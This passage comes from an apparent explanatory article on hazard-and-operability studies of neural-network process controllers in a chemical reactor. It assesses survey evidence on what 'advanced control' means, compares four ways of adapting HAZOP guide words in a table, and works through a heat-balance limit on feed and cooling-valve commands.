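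The survey is weak evidence about the industry. Jogia and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn groups, so the respondents chose themselves, and only 24 of the 54 gave complete answers. Even a random sample of 24 would leave a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on the 71%. Still, the confusion could matter in a HAZOP, because one engineer may take "advanced control" to mean a predictive controller whose objective anyone can read, while another thinks of a neural network.

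Jogia and colleagues propose reserving the term for processes so automated that people have no final say and cannot see the decisions. This definition may be too narrow, since it could exclude the Yokkaichi controller, which operators could switch off. In a later paper, *Skills and expertise required by chemical engineers to adopt new technologies* (2024), they cite some evidence that experienced specialists are leaving the chemical industry. If so, plants may lose the people best able to say what a command should have been.

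### How the four positions fare

The choice of reference affects how well each approach to guide words works.

| Approach | Old controller | Calculated optimum | Operating envelope | Effect on the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the standard words | All apply, but improvements look like faults | All apply, if the model is right | "More" and "less" apply only where the clamp already acts | The words fit the temperature better than the command |
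| Add words | "Intermittent" may flag useful new moves | "Drift" can show the error growing over months | "Invalid" still applies | "Drift" can describe a shrinking temperature margin |
| Change the parameters | Rate and direction may differ for good reasons | The model can give a right rate and ratio | Each parameter can have its own limits | The heat balance can supply limits on ratio and duration |
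| Start from the control loop | Useful mainly for finding scenarios | Useful for testing scenarios | Limits become constraints to check | The natural reference |

The approach that keeps the standard guide words depends most on u*. A team can't call a command "late" without knowing what it should have been and when, so this approach needs the old controller or a model. Some added words require much less information. A team can recognise "not a number" as invalid without any reference, and can find a valve that changes direction every minute from the record of commands alone, though it would still have to decide whether the movement was justified.

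Changing the parameters lets a team state part of the intent, such as the direction in which the cooling valve should respond to temperature. The heat balance limits the ratio of feed to valve opening but doesn't give the right value of either. With 26 °C water, the reactor settles above 90 °C if the feed in m³/h is more than about 0.27 times the valve opening in percent. The heatwave pair has a ratio of 0.295, which is above this limit.

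Starting from the control loop avoids u*, which works well for a controller that is better because it acts differently, but less well for commands that are merely poor. If the network sends 9 m³/h on the cool day when 12 would be safe, the plant loses a quarter of its possible production. The analysts will notice this only if they listed lost production among the losses and someone can say how much the reactor should have made.
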